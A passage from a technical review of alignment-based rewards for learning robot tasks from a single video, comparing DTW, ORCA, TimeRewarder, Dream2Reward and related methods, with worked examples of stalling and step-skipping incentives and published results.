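finishing: −12 + 11b

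best stall: −10 + 9b

Finishing earns more only if b exceeds 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, b must exceed about 1.64, because most of the extra bonus for finishing arrives late. The right size for b therefore depends on the frame distances, the discount factor and the spacing of the demonstration.

A large bonus also encourages the agent to hurry. Suppose the demonstration is A, B, C, D, with a distance of 1 between different states, and the agent has six frames. An agent that visits all four states and then waits at D earns 0 + b + 2b + 3b + 3b + 3b = 12b. An agent that skips B reaches the high indices one step sooner and earns at least 14b, minus a DTW penalty of 1, so skipping B earns more when b is above 0.5.

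A bonus at every step can also reward stalling if the episode ends when the task is complete. With ten demonstration frames and 50 steps left, an agent that waits at the second-last frame collects 8b per step, or 400b in all, while an agent that finishes collects 9b once. A bonus at every step is safer when all episodes have the same length.

### Paying only for new progress

The designer can instead give b only when the agent reaches a higher index than before. In the example with A, B, C and D, both agents then receive 3b, and the agent that visits B gets the higher total reward because its DTW penalty is smaller.

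On the line, however, this version gives every agent 2b, including one that never moves, because the alignment has to pair the last agent frame with the last demonstration frame, which has index 2. An index taken from a DTW alignment is therefore a poor measure of progress, since the alignment assigns it whether or not the agent reached that point in the demonstration.

Without a bonus for progress, the incentive to advance has to come from the distances. If the program adds a bonus b once for each new demonstrated position that the agent actually reaches, finishing earns −12 + 2b and the best stall earns −10 + b, so finishing earns more when b exceeds 2.

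Huey and colleagues included a hand-written reward of this general kind, called Threshold, among their baselines. It tracks one demonstration frame at a time and moves on to the next only when the match with the current one scores above a fixed threshold, 0.90 on Meta-World and 0.70 for the humanoid. The reward has one term for the number of frames completed so far and another for the match with the current frame. An agent can't earn credit for later frames by skipping an earlier one. But a single frame that the agent never matches above the threshold blocks further progress, and a threshold low enough to avoid this may count a hand near the handle as a hand on it.

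A one-time reward also gives the agent no reason to preserve what it has done. It can open the drawer, collect the reward and close the drawer again. The usual solution is to subtract reward for lost progress at the same rate, so that going forward and then back earns zero net reward before discounting.

*TimeRewarder* learns such a signed measure from videos. In training, a model sees two frames from the same demonstration, at positions u and v, and predicts how far apart they are in time:

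target = (v − u)/(N − 1)

The target is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. The program samples pairs in both orders and favours short gaps, because the reward depends on small changes. During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the model's prediction for two neighbouring agent frames. Two identical frames should score zero, since swapping them changes the sign of the target but not the input.

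Suppose such a model has learned that each cell on the line is a tenth of the way to the goal. Its rewards would be:

| Behaviour | Total | Discounted, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to 10 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Walk to 5 and stop | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Wait at 0, take three steps at the end | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 |

The behaviours are in the right order in both columns. Discounting made waiting at the start the highest-scoring of these behaviours under the DTW reward, but here it encourages the agent to make progress early.

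The total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends, if the model's predictions are consistent with one another. Skipping a step therefore does not reduce the reward unless the omission is visible in later frames. *TimeRewarder* gives an example from a single failed trajectory, in which an agent imitates the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. The model's progress estimate rose only when the agent moved the window, while two other learned rewards mistakenly rewarded the similar motion. An ablation gives broader support for using reversed pairs. Without them, performance fell sharply on Stick-push and Basketball, where the model counted failed grasps as partial progress.

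Motions that go back and forth are harder. *TimeRewarder* describes a hand that passes through the same position twice, once on the way to a drawer, with 4 steps left, and once on the way back, with 1 step left. A model that sees single frames may assign both visits the average, 2.5 steps. The next correct step after the first visit leads to a state with 3 steps left, so it looks like a step backwards. An agent could collect half the total reward by reaching the ambiguous position and then lose some by continuing, which gives it an incentive to stall. The proposed remedy is to give the model a short history of frames.

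The method also needs resources that most designers with one video lack. The main experiments used 100 videos per task and added a success signal weighted at ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 episodes. With both, agents reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 frames of experience. In a separate test on three tasks, a model trained on one simulated demonstration led to low success rates, and adding 20 videos of people doing the task raised them substantially.

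### Scoring the movement itself

A progress score can stay high after something has gone wrong. For example, a robot that drops an object beside its target may look almost finished. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the agent's latest movement with the movement a successful robot would have made from the same situation.

Their model receives a written instruction and four recent frames, and predicts the features of a successful frame half a second later. Subtracting the current features gives a predicted change v. The program waits half a second, measures the actual change u and compares the two in direction and size:

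direction: a = cos(u, v)

size: m = exp( −|log(‖u‖/‖v‖)| )

reward = a · m − 0.3(1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The reward is 1 for a movement of the right size and direction, and −1 for a movement of the right size in the opposite direction. If the agent stands still when the model predicts movement, m falls to almost zero and the reward is about −0.3 at every step. The agent therefore receives the penalty during the stall, and the total grows the longer the stall lasts.

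The size comparison penalizes slow agents. Even if the direction is perfect, the reward is only 0.35 at half the predicted speed and negative below about 23% of it. An agent that needs five steps for each step in the reference would lose reward by doing the task correctly. The model learns from large collections of human and robot videos, so its predictions don't copy the pace of one demonstrator, but the reward still assumes a normal speed, which DTW does not.

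Zhang and colleagues also prove that the comparison can separate two movements with the same progress score. If a successful and a failed movement end at the same progress value, any reward computed from that value alone is the same for both. Comparing directions gives the successful movement a higher reward if it is better aligned with the prediction and both movements match its size equally well. The result is true almost by definition, and its usefulness depends on how good the prediction is.

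In recordings of real robots, the reward fell when a grasp stalled, while two progress-based rewards often stayed high. Over 400 recordings, the average reward separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure is hard to interpret because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all 166 failures came from a trained policy, so a reward that only distinguished human control from policy control would also score well.

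Training gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to close a simulated microwave, using either their own reward or Robo-Dopamine, a progress-based reward model. They rescaled each reward to between 0 and 1 and compared it with the true success rate over the last quarter of the evaluations. The gap was 0.001 for their reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine, whose agents often scored well without closing the door. The comparison covers only one other reward model and two tasks, both of which involve closing something. It doesn't test whether an agent completes a long series of steps in order, and the model's four frames of history cover only about a second.

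### How ORCA measures ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues proposed Ordered Coverage Alignment (ORCA), a reward that keeps a record of the whole episode and needs only one video. At each step, it estimates the probability that the agent has covered all the earlier demonstration frames in order and is now at the last one.

The program first converts each distance in the cost matrix into a score between 0 and 1:

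P(t,j) = exp( −λ d(t,j) )

A perfect match scores 1, and the parameter λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. It is safer to read the scores as degrees of match than as probabilities. Huey and colleagues call P a probability, but the scores for different demonstration frames don't have to add up to 1.

The program then fills in a coverage table. C(t,j) measures how well the agent has covered demonstration frames 1 to j, in order, by step t:

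C(t,j) = max{ C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) · P(t,j) }

For the first demonstration frame, C(t,1) is the best match so far. For later frames, the first option keeps the coverage the agent already had, and the second multiplies the coverage of the previous frames by the current match with frame j. A frame's coverage never falls over time and never exceeds the coverage of the frames before it.

The reward is:

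R(t) = C(t,N−1) · P(t,N)

If C(t,N) were the reward, an agent could reach the final state once, leave, and keep receiving reward, because coverage never falls. Multiplying C(t,N) by the current match with the last demonstration frame requires the agent to stay there to keep receiving reward.

The drawer episode from the beginning shows the calculation, with λ = 1:

| Agent frame | C(t,1) | C(t,2) | P(t,3) | Reward |
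|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the agent only reaches the handle in frame 4, the last reward is 0.61 and the first three stay the same. Under DTW, the same change to frame 4 altered the reward for frame 3. ORCA's reward at step t doesn't depend on later frames, except for the few used when a program averages distances over neighbouring pairs. It still depends on earlier frames, so an agent that sees only the current state can't fully predict it.

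### What changes compared with DTW

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the reward can also be written as:

R(t) = exp( −λ · cost of the cheapest ordered match up to step t )

This match assigns each demonstration frame to one agent frame. The assignments never go back in time, and the last demonstration frame must be assigned to the current agent frame. Agent frames with no demonstration frame assigned to them add nothing to the cost. DTW includes every agent frame in the cost, which is why walking between widely spaced demonstration frames could have a higher cost than standing still.

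On the line with λ = 1, finishing earns a total of about 1.58 and stopping at 5 earns about 0.04. Discounting at γ = 0.9 lowers these to 0.59 and 0.02, but finishing still earns far more. The frames between the demonstrated positions no longer count against the agent, and each step at 5 earns little because the last demonstration frame is still far away.

ORCA also fixes the earlier case in which an agent that finished and held its final pose at a distance of 0.02 for 100 frames scored below a stalled agent with 0.7 in penalties for unreached frames. If both matched the earlier frames perfectly, ORCA would give the finished agent about 0.98 per step and the stalled agent about 0.5.

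The treatment of order changes too. This table uses the demonstration A, B, C, D again, with λ = 1, and shows the ORCA reward on the agent's last frame:

| Agent's frames | DTW cost | ORCA reward on the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, C, D | 1 | 0.37 |
| A, C, B, D | 2 | 0.37 |
| A, C, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| D, C, B, A | 4 | 0.05 |

Doing B too late now earns the same final reward as leaving it out, whereas under DTW it was worse. An agent that skips B, notices, and goes back to do both B and C recovers the full reward. Going back also earns more in total over five frames, with 1.69 for A, C, B, C, D and 1.29 for skipping B and waiting at D. This is a clear advantage over DTW for a robot that should correct its mistakes.

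One of *TimeRewarder*'s two criticisms of ORCA is that taking a maximum allows frame skipping without penalty. This is true for agent frames, which ORCA ignores on purpose, but not for demonstration frames, because each one contributes a factor to the product. Skipping a demonstration frame at distance 1 multiplies every later reward by 0.37. The penalty is negligible only when the skipped frame looks much like one the agent did reach.

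The arithmetic does support the other criticism, that multiplication penalises long matches. If a good agent has an average distance of 0.05 from each demonstration frame, its best reward per step at λ = 1 is about 0.11 for a 45-frame video and 0.002 for a 125-frame one. The reward shrinks as the number of frames grows, even if the task is the same. A designer can compensate by lowering λ or using fewer frames, but both changes also reduce the penalty for skipping a step.

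### What the propositions guarantee

Huey and colleagues support ORCA with two propositions, which use "occupied" to mean that the match score is close to 1.

Proposition 4.1 compares two trajectories that both occupy demonstration frame j at step t. They are identical except that only one of them occupied frame j−1 before step t. That trajectory, which occupied the frames in order, gets the higher reward at step t.

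Proposition 4.2, on coverage, applies to two agents that have identical histories and occupy frame j−1 at step t−1. At step t, one stays there and the other moves closer to frame j than either has been before. The agent that moves gets the higher reward for that step.

The second proposition doesn't hold as stated. A counterexample is a demonstration with positions 0, −3 and 3, where the distance is the squared difference in position and λ = 1. The agent is at 0 and should go to −3 next. If it stays, its distances to the two remaining frames are 9 and 9, so the reward is exp(−18). If it moves to −1, the distances are 4 and 16, and the reward falls to exp(−20) because moving towards the next frame also takes the agent further from the final one.

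The proof shows that C(t,j) rises and treats everything else as identical, but the agent's new position also changes P(t,N) and how well it matches any other frames still to come. The proposition also needs the condition that the move loses no more on those later frames than it gains on frame j. Changing the distance to absolute differences doesn't remove the problem, because both rewards are then exp(−6) and moving still isn't better.

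Over a whole episode, ORCA still gives the correct behaviour more reward in this example. An agent that visits −3 and then walks to 3, one cell per step, earns about 1.39 in ten frames, while one that goes straight to 3 and waits earns about 0.001. But the immediate reward falls to exp(−36) on the way to −3, whereas a first step towards 3 raises it to exp(−13). A learning algorithm that hasn't yet seen a complete episode therefore gets a signal to skip the detour. The same can happen when a robot has to fetch a tool that lies away from the object it's needed for.

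The propositions also do not fully establish the requirements they are meant to support. Huey and colleagues require that a trajectory with more coverage have a higher cumulative reward, but both propositions compare the reward at a single step. An agent with less coverage can still collect more reward in total if it starts collecting sooner.

### Partial credit for a missing step

The grasping example shows how this can happen. The agent that grasped and carried the block had a total distance of 0.2, and the agent that skipped the grasp had 0.7. If their ordered matches have the same total distances, ORCA with λ = 1 gives the first agent a reward of about 0.82 and the second about 0.50 for each step they spend at the end.

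Suppose that skipping the grasp leaves 60 steps at the end and grasping properly leaves 35. The agent that skips collects a reward of 29.8 in those remaining steps, and the agent that grasps collects 28.7. Skipping earns more even though the agent that grasps always succeeds. In general, grasping has to leave at least 61% as many steps at the end as skipping does to earn as much reward there.

If both leave the same amount of time, attempting the grasp is better once the success rate exceeds about 54%, because an agent that gets stuck by the block whenever the grasp fails still earns about 0.12 per step. Under DTW, without discounting, the threshold was about 74%.

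Raising λ increases the penalty for a missing step. At λ = 5, the rewards per step are 0.37 with the grasp and 0.03 without it, so the time saved by skipping the grasp no longer makes up for the lower reward. But the agent that is stuck now gets only about 0.00003 per step, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. A designer has to choose λ large enough that skipping an important step clearly lowers the reward, and small enough that an unskilled agent's reward rises measurably as it improves. Huey and colleagues used λ = 1.

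Image features make the problem worse. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so at λ = 1 no single demonstration frame can reduce the reward by more than a factor of about 7. If a step fills only one frame of a sped-up video, an agent that skips the step keeps at least 14% of its reward, and usually much more.

ORCA can reward a near miss almost as much as success. In the corridor example, with λ = 1 and the side trip shown as a single frame at the switch, an agent that touches the switch earns about 1.42. An agent that turns back one cell too early saves two steps, waits at the end and earns about 1.26. At γ = 0.9, the difference shrinks to about 2%. Unlike DTW, ORCA ranks the two agents correctly, but a small error in the distances could reverse the order.

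Huey and colleagues describe the same conflict in their experiments. An agent can cover every demonstration frame equally well, which is often slower, or quickly cover most frames well and a few only partly. If those few frames are essential, the agent fails. They call these outcomes local minima, but the calculation above shows that partial coverage can be the best policy under the reward.

Huey and colleagues give the example of Stick-push, in which a robot arm has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. An agent trained on ORCA from the start goes directly to the bottle and pushes it without the stick. They explain that the arm appears close to the stick at the beginning, so the agent gets partial credit for the early frames without grasping anything. It then gets high coverage for the frames in which the bottle moves.

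### Starting from a slower agent

Huey and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent with the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training, then switch to ORCA. TemporalOT rewards the agent for spending equal time at every demonstration frame. This is useful early in training because it makes the agent spend time near steps that it would otherwise rush past.

On Stick-push, the TemporalOT agent didn't solve the task either. It moved slowly and never picked up the stick. After the switch to ORCA, the agent learned to grasp the stick quickly and push the bottle with it. The policy it had learned under TemporalOT already tried each part of the task, so it was more likely to discover the grasp and the reward that follows. ORCA's reward then encouraged it to move faster.

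Pretraining changes where the search begins but not the ORCA reward. If skipping a step earns more in total, a long enough search can still find that behaviour. Pretraining works when the complete behaviour earns more but the agent has trouble finding it, so a designer should compare the two totals before relying on it.

Pretraining also depends on the first reward teaching something useful. On Basketball and Door-open with sped-up videos, agents pretrained with TemporalOT had no success by the halfway point, and agents trained on ORCA from the start did better because they had more time with it. TemporalOT also failed almost completely on the humanoid tasks, where an unstable body makes it hard to spend equal time in each pose, and pretraining gave no overall benefit on those tasks.

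### When the camera or the body gets in the way

One of the two limits of ORCA that Huey and colleagues name is that, like DTW, it relies on a good visual distance. Neither λ nor pretraining can restore details that the vision model misses.

A distance can also be wrong. In the humanoid experiments, the network that predicted joint positions had seen few images of falls, so it sometimes predicted an upright pose for a falling robot, which raised the reward. Huey and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar images and multiplied the reward by its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. They also added a reward for staying upright.

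Multiplying by confidence works because ORCA's rewards are positive, so low confidence lowers them. It would have the opposite effect on a DTW reward, which is never positive. A reward of −2 multiplied by a confidence of 0.1 becomes −0.2, so the agent would benefit from reaching states that the network doesn't recognise. With DTW, a designer needs to shift the rewards above zero before multiplying, or subtract a penalty for low confidence instead.

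The second limit is that the agent may never be able to reach some frames in the demonstration, for instance because its arm is too short. Huey and colleagues say the policy will then fail, and suggest that future work could identify the reachable frames during training.

If the agent can come no closer than a distance u to one demonstration frame, that frame multiplies every later reward by at most exp(−λu). Where all sensible behaviours come equally close, this factor is the same for each of them and doesn't change their ranking. It still makes the reward smaller. At λ = 1, five frames that each stay 0.2 away reduce it to 37% of what it would have been. This can cause trouble if the designer adds another reward, such as the one for staying upright, because imitation then counts for less relative to it.

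The result is worse if approaching the unreachable frame interferes with the rest of the task. A humanoid might lean further and further to match an arm position, then fall. The last demonstration frame needs particular care because the agent's distance from it affects the reward at every step. If the agent can't reproduce the final pose, the designer should end the video earlier or replace the final frame with one the agent can reach.

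## What agents trained on alignment rewards did

Huey and colleagues trained agents on a DTW reward, and the agents almost never completed a task when the demonstration video ran faster than they could move. Other researchers got good results from DTW in navigation and planning, under conditions that give agents less incentive to stall.

### The comparison with ORCA

Huey and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks for one million steps each and on four humanoid tasks for two million steps each. They trained three times for each combination of task and reward, then tested each final policy in 10 randomly generated environments (8 for the humanoid). They computed frame distances using ResNet50 for Meta-World and, for the humanoid, a network they had trained on 9,038 images to predict joint positions.

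On Meta-World, each agent learned from either the original video or the sped-up version, which runs five to ten times faster after the first fifth. The ten-frame humanoid videos were always too fast to follow.

The Meta-World score is the expert-normalised return, the agent's number of successful time steps divided by the expert's. An agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1, and one that always finishes late can score as low as one that often fails. The humanoid tasks have no expert, so their score is the number of successful steps, up to 120. A step counts if the robot is upright and its arms are close to the target pose.

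| Reward | Meta-World, sped-up video | Meta-World, original speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

Huey and colleagues also tested RoboCLIP, which encodes each video as a whole and gives a reward only at the last step. It failed on every sped-up video, averaged 0.05 at the original speed and reached 11.9 on the humanoid.

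### Sped-up videos

With sped-up videos, DTW scored zero on nine of the ten tasks and 0.05 on the other. It failed even on Door-close, one of the two tasks that Huey and colleagues classify as easy, where Threshold scored 0.34 and ORCA 0.88.

Huey and colleagues describe ORCA's average as 4.5 times that of TemporalOT, the best method that matches individual frames. Threshold, their simple hand-written reward, did better than TemporalOT, and ORCA's average is about three times Threshold's.

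ORCA's results also varied widely between tasks. Five tasks (Button-press, Door-close, Door-open, Window-open and Stick-push) account for about 90% of its total score. On Push, Basketball and Hand-insert, it scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A better reward for ordered coverage therefore did not solve the tasks that require handling a small object precisely.

Huey and colleagues also varied the amount of misalignment. They divided the videos of three tasks into five segments each and made one or three segments up to ten times faster or up to six times slower. TemporalOT's returns fell sharply with any misalignment, while ORCA's stayed higher throughout. Slowing the videos down reduced ORCA's returns more than speeding them up did. The experiment didn't include DTW, so we can't tell from it how large a speed difference a DTW reward tolerates.

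### Videos at the original speed

DTW did better with videos at the original speed, though its average was still less than half that of optimal transport. It did comparatively well on the first three tasks in this table and badly on the last two:

| Task | DTW | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-lock | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Basketball | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
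| Hand-insert | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Door-open | 0.40 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Window-open | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

On Basketball, DTW had the highest average of all the rewards tested, but the lead is small. With three training runs, the standard errors (0.05 for DTW and 0.08 for TemporalOT) are as large as the differences. The Hand-insert result is more informative because it shows that a plain DTW reward can train an agent to complete a manipulation task when the video's pace suits the agent.

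The low average at the original speed is harder to explain than the failure on sped-up videos. In the line example, stopping had a lower total cost than finishing only when the demonstration frames were several agent steps apart. At the original speed the frames are about one step apart, so finishing should have the lower total cost.

Discounting is a possible explanation, since γ = 0.9 almost removes DTW's final penalty for unreached frames. Optimal transport has no such penalty, so discounting affects it less. An agent that waits before it starts would also lose many successful steps even if it eventually finished, so a lower score could reflect either late starts or failure in some episodes. Huey and colleagues did not train DTW agents with several values of γ, which would be needed to test the explanation.

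ORCA's lead at the original speed depends on pretraining. Agents trained only on ORCA averaged 0.33, below those trained on either optimal transport or TemporalOT. Agents trained first on TemporalOT and then on ORCA averaged 0.57.

### The humanoid tasks

On the humanoid tasks, DTW had the lowest average score of all seven rewards. But when the robot had to raise its left arm, DTW scored 11.4, roughly twice as much as optimal transport (5.4) and TemporalOT (5.3), though far less than ORCA (81.6).

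The size of ORCA's advantage depends on the baseline. Huey and colleagues report a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, using TemporalOT's average of 6.55. But ordinary optimal transport scores 14.7 in their full results. Compared with that, ORCA's improvement is about threefold, or fourfold without pretraining.

The humanoid reward may also have put DTW and optimal transport at a disadvantage. The published formula multiplies every matching reward by a score for how familiar the image looks, including the DTW and optimal transport rewards, which are never positive. If the training code follows this formula, agents trained on those two rewards had the incentive described earlier to reach states the network didn't recognise, such as falls, and part of ORCA's lead comes from the sign of the reward.

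### How strong is the evidence for stalling?

Huey and colleagues show one DTW agent stalling on Meta-World, in the Lever-pull task, where the robot has to pull a lever upwards. The agent got stuck at an intermediate stage of the demonstration, as their grid-world counterexample predicts.

One example can't show how often stalling caused the other failures. An agent scores zero whether it stalls, skips a grasp or never starts moving, and Huey and colleagues don't count how many agents did each.

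The comparison with ORCA doesn't isolate the cause either, because ORCA differs from DTW in several ways at once. It ignores agent frames that match nothing, multiplies match scores instead of adding distances, and gives positive rewards. An ablation would change only one property of the DTW reward, for example by limiting how many agent frames can share a demonstration frame, but the baselines included neither slope-constrained DTW nor soft-DTW. The results are strong evidence that plain DTW failed in this setting, but the explanation that stalling caused the failure is based on the counterexample and a few illustrations.

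### Normalised DTW in navigation

An earlier experiment had a better outcome. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, trained agents to follow written directions through simulated indoor spaces. They compared the agent's route Q with a reference path R using normalised DTW:

nDTW = exp( −DTW(R,Q) / (|R| · d_th) )

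Here |R| is the number of points on the reference path, and d_th is the distance from the goal within which stopping counts as success. In their experiments, d_th was 3 metres. The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the routes diverge.

After every move, the agent received the change in this score:

r(i) = nDTW(route up to point i+1) − nDTW(route up to point i)

An agent that stopped close enough to the goal also received a bonus of 1 − d/d_th, where d is its remaining distance to the goal, and an agent that failed received no bonus. For comparison, Ilharco and colleagues trained other agents on a goal reward, which gave them credit for getting closer to the goal and, at the end, +1 for success or −1 for failure.

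They used two datasets. The reference paths in Room-to-Room (R2R) lead directly to the goal, while those in Room-for-Room (R4R) are more winding and may even return to the start. These are percentages on the "unseen" validation sets:

| Dataset | Training reward | Success rate | nDTW | nDTW, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | Goal | 43.7 | 54.4 | 36.1 |
| R2R | nDTW | 44.4 | 58.3 | 38.3 |
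| R4R | Goal | 28.7 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
| R4R | nDTW | 28.5 | 30.4 | 12.6 |

Agents trained on nDTW reached the goal about as often as the others but followed the reference path more closely. Their nDTW scores were higher, as expected, and a separate measure of path coverage also rose, from 53.5 to 57.5 on R2R and from 33.4 to 35.4 on R4R. The gains are modest, and the table doesn't show variation between training runs. The two rewards treat the end of the episode differently, so some of the improvement may not come from DTW.

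### Why stalling matters less there

The navigation agents had little reason to stall, partly because they were rewarded for each improvement in their score as it happened. Suppose a reference path has five points, 2 metres apart. By the formula, an agent that walks along it scores 0.26 at the start, then 0.45, 0.67, 0.88 and 1. The starting score already includes the penalty for the unreached points. Each step forward immediately removes part of that penalty, while standing still earns nothing. Discounting therefore encourages the agent to make progress early, whereas in the standard DTW reward it reduces the weight of a penalty that comes at the end.

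Rewarding improvements in the score would not be enough to prevent stalling when demonstration frames are widely spaced. In the earlier line example, with frames at 0, 5 and 10 and d_th set to 3, finishing raises the score from 0.19 to 0.26, but the best stall raises it to 0.33. Navigation avoids this problem because the agent moves between points on a graph and the reference path uses the same points, so an agent that follows the path passes through no unmatched positions.

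The success reward gives further protection. nDTW lies between 0 and 1, so a failed route can never gain a full point more from it than a successful one. Stopping exactly at the goal adds 1 point, so before discounting, a route that does this always earns more than one that fails. Computing this reward requires the goal's location, which a designer who has only a video can't supply.

The distances are more reliable too. The program measures them in metres along the navigation graph, so they keep growing with the length of the remaining route, whereas distances between image features level off. The agent also ends the episode by stopping, so there is no long wait in which small mismatches could add up.

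### Planning with DTW and imitating the result

*Action-Constrained Imitation Learning* (Yeh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses DTW to plan movements for a robot that must learn from a stronger one. The weaker robot, for example an arm with a lower torque limit, may need more steps to pass through the same states.

Their method, DTWIL, first produces a new demonstration that respects the robot's limits:

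1. A learned model of the robot's dynamics simulates many allowed action sequences, each H steps long.
2. The program computes the DTW distance between each simulated sequence and the next H steps of the expert's recording. A pointer marks where in the recording the robot currently is.
3. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
4. The pointer moves forward if the alignment pairs the robot's new state with the next expert state. The program then plans again.

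A policy then learns from these new demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It never trains on a DTW reward. The method needs the expert's states and mixes the expert's actions into the plans, so a designer with only a video can't use it.

Yeh and colleagues compared DTW with a point-by-point distance in the planning step. The following table shows the average returns over three seeds for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, along with the results of cloning the original expert directly:

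| Limit on Hopper | Direct cloning | Planning, point by point | Planning with DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each action | 2,205 | 1,054 | 2,845 |
| Total power | 1,234 | 1,246 | 2,874 |

DTW produced returns more than twice those of the point-by-point distance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DTW raised returns from 2,158 to 2,669 under one limit and from 2,279 to 2,637 under another. These results support the original reason for using DTW, that it lets a slower imitator follow the same path.

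Yeh and colleagues also compared DTWIL with eight other imitation methods on eight combinations of task and limit, allowing 50,000 environment steps for training. DTWIL's trajectories had the lowest DTW distance from the expert in every case, but its return was the highest in only four and tied for highest in a fifth. In one table-wiping task, DTWIL's trajectories were much closer to the expert than those of a competing method, BCO (a DTW distance of 9.6 against 22.9), but earned a lower return (70 against 91).

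The planner has less reason to stall than an agent trained on a DTW reward. Each plan ends within H steps, and the penalty for unreached states counts in full because the planner applies no discount. The robot also has no spare steps, because it is no faster than the expert and each plan has only as many steps as expert states to cover.

Repeated planning could still cause a stall if only a few, widely spaced states were left. In the line example, if the agent is at 5 and only position 10 remains, the plan with the lowest DTW cost is to wait and move only at the end. The agent would carry out the first action, a wait, then replan and wait again. Nothing in the reported results suggests that this happened, but a designer who combines this kind of planning with a sparse demonstration should check for it.

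### Rewards based on the nearest frame

DTW's rules about order and end points add complexity, and Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested how much of this kind of structure a reward needs. Their simplest reward, Min-Dist, compares each agent state with the closest state anywhere in the demonstration:

r(t) = −min d(t,j), over all demonstration frames j

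An agent that starts in the same state as the demonstration can therefore get a perfect score by never moving.

Their other reward, Seg-Match, divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the agent has time steps. At step t, it compares the agent only with the closest state in segment t. If the agent and the demonstration have the same number of steps, Seg-Match compares them at equal time indices, which is the method DTW was meant to improve on.

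Dong and colleagues trained agents on nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstrations per task and five seeds. They compared both rewards with optimal transport and TemporalOT, but not with DTW or ORCA:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Min-Dist | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 43.5% |
| Seg-Match | 45.9% |
| Seg-Match, smoothed over time | 48.8% |
| TemporalOT | 50.0% |

Min-Dist failed on every task. Dong and colleagues explain that it can give high rewards to states from the wrong phase of the task, such as the initial state. Seg-Match performed nearly as well as TemporalOT without solving a matching problem, so a fixed timetable was enough when the agent and expert moved at similar speeds.

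That schedule would not suit the sped-up videos used by Huey and colleagues. With 45 demonstration frames and 125 agent steps, Seg-Match assigns one demonstration frame to each of the first 45 steps and compares every later step with the final frame. An agent moving at the original speed would still be in the middle of the task at step 45. After that, the reward would depend only on how close the agent was to the final frame, so the agent could earn more by skipping the remaining intermediate parts of the task.

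The results were very different when agents learned from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. On nine locomotion datasets, Min-Dist scored a total of 679, optimal transport 662, TemporalOT 695 and Seg-Match 709. On six maze datasets, Min-Dist had the highest total, 404, while the others scored between 383 and 385. These agents were trained with the IQL algorithm. With another algorithm, ReBRAC, and tuned settings, all four rewards had almost the same total on the locomotion datasets.

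The difference probably arises because algorithms of this kind keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The policy can exploit a reward for standing still only if the recordings contain something similar, whereas an agent that explores can discover the exploit on its own. Good results on recorded data therefore don't show that a reward is safe for online training.

Min-Dist's failure is also relevant to DTW, because a DTW reward with γ = 0.9 gives a stalled agent little more reason to move than Min-Dist does. If an agent follows the demonstration in order and then stalls at a matching frame, DTW and Min-Dist give it the same reward at every step until the last few, when DTW adds the penalty for the unreached frames. At γ = 0.9, which Dong and colleagues also used on Meta-World, discounting makes that penalty negligible until late in the episode.

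## Testing a reward before and during training

A designer can find many of these faults without training an agent. An alignment reward needs only a sequence of frames, so the designer can score a trajectory that no agent has produced. If an incomplete trajectory scores higher than a complete one, training may lead an agent to produce the incomplete one.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of computation and can lead designers to tune the reward to one algorithm or environment.

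Comparing just two trajectories can reveal a serious fault in a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Staying parked is obviously better, but under seven of nine published driving rewards, the trajectory that crashes has the higher total.

### Trajectories to score

For a DTW reward, a useful test set contains these trajectories:

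| Trajectory | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, normal speed | Record the robot doing the task | Reference score |
| Complete, but slow | Record it with pauses or a late start | Tolerance of slow agents |
| Frozen at a demonstration frame, once for every frame | Play the video to that frame, then repeat the image | Stalling |
| Frozen until the last few steps | Repeat the first image, then play as much as fits | Delay |
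| One segment omitted, once for every essential step | Cut the segment and hold the final image longer | Skipping |
| Two segments swapped | Exchange them in the video | Reordering |
| Right movement, no effect | Record the robot with an empty gripper | Details the vision model misses |
| Task done, then undone | Record the robot closing the drawer again | Lost progress |

The last two rows follow *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 1,117 robot videos that includes such cases. If the task allows either order, the swapped trajectory counts as complete.

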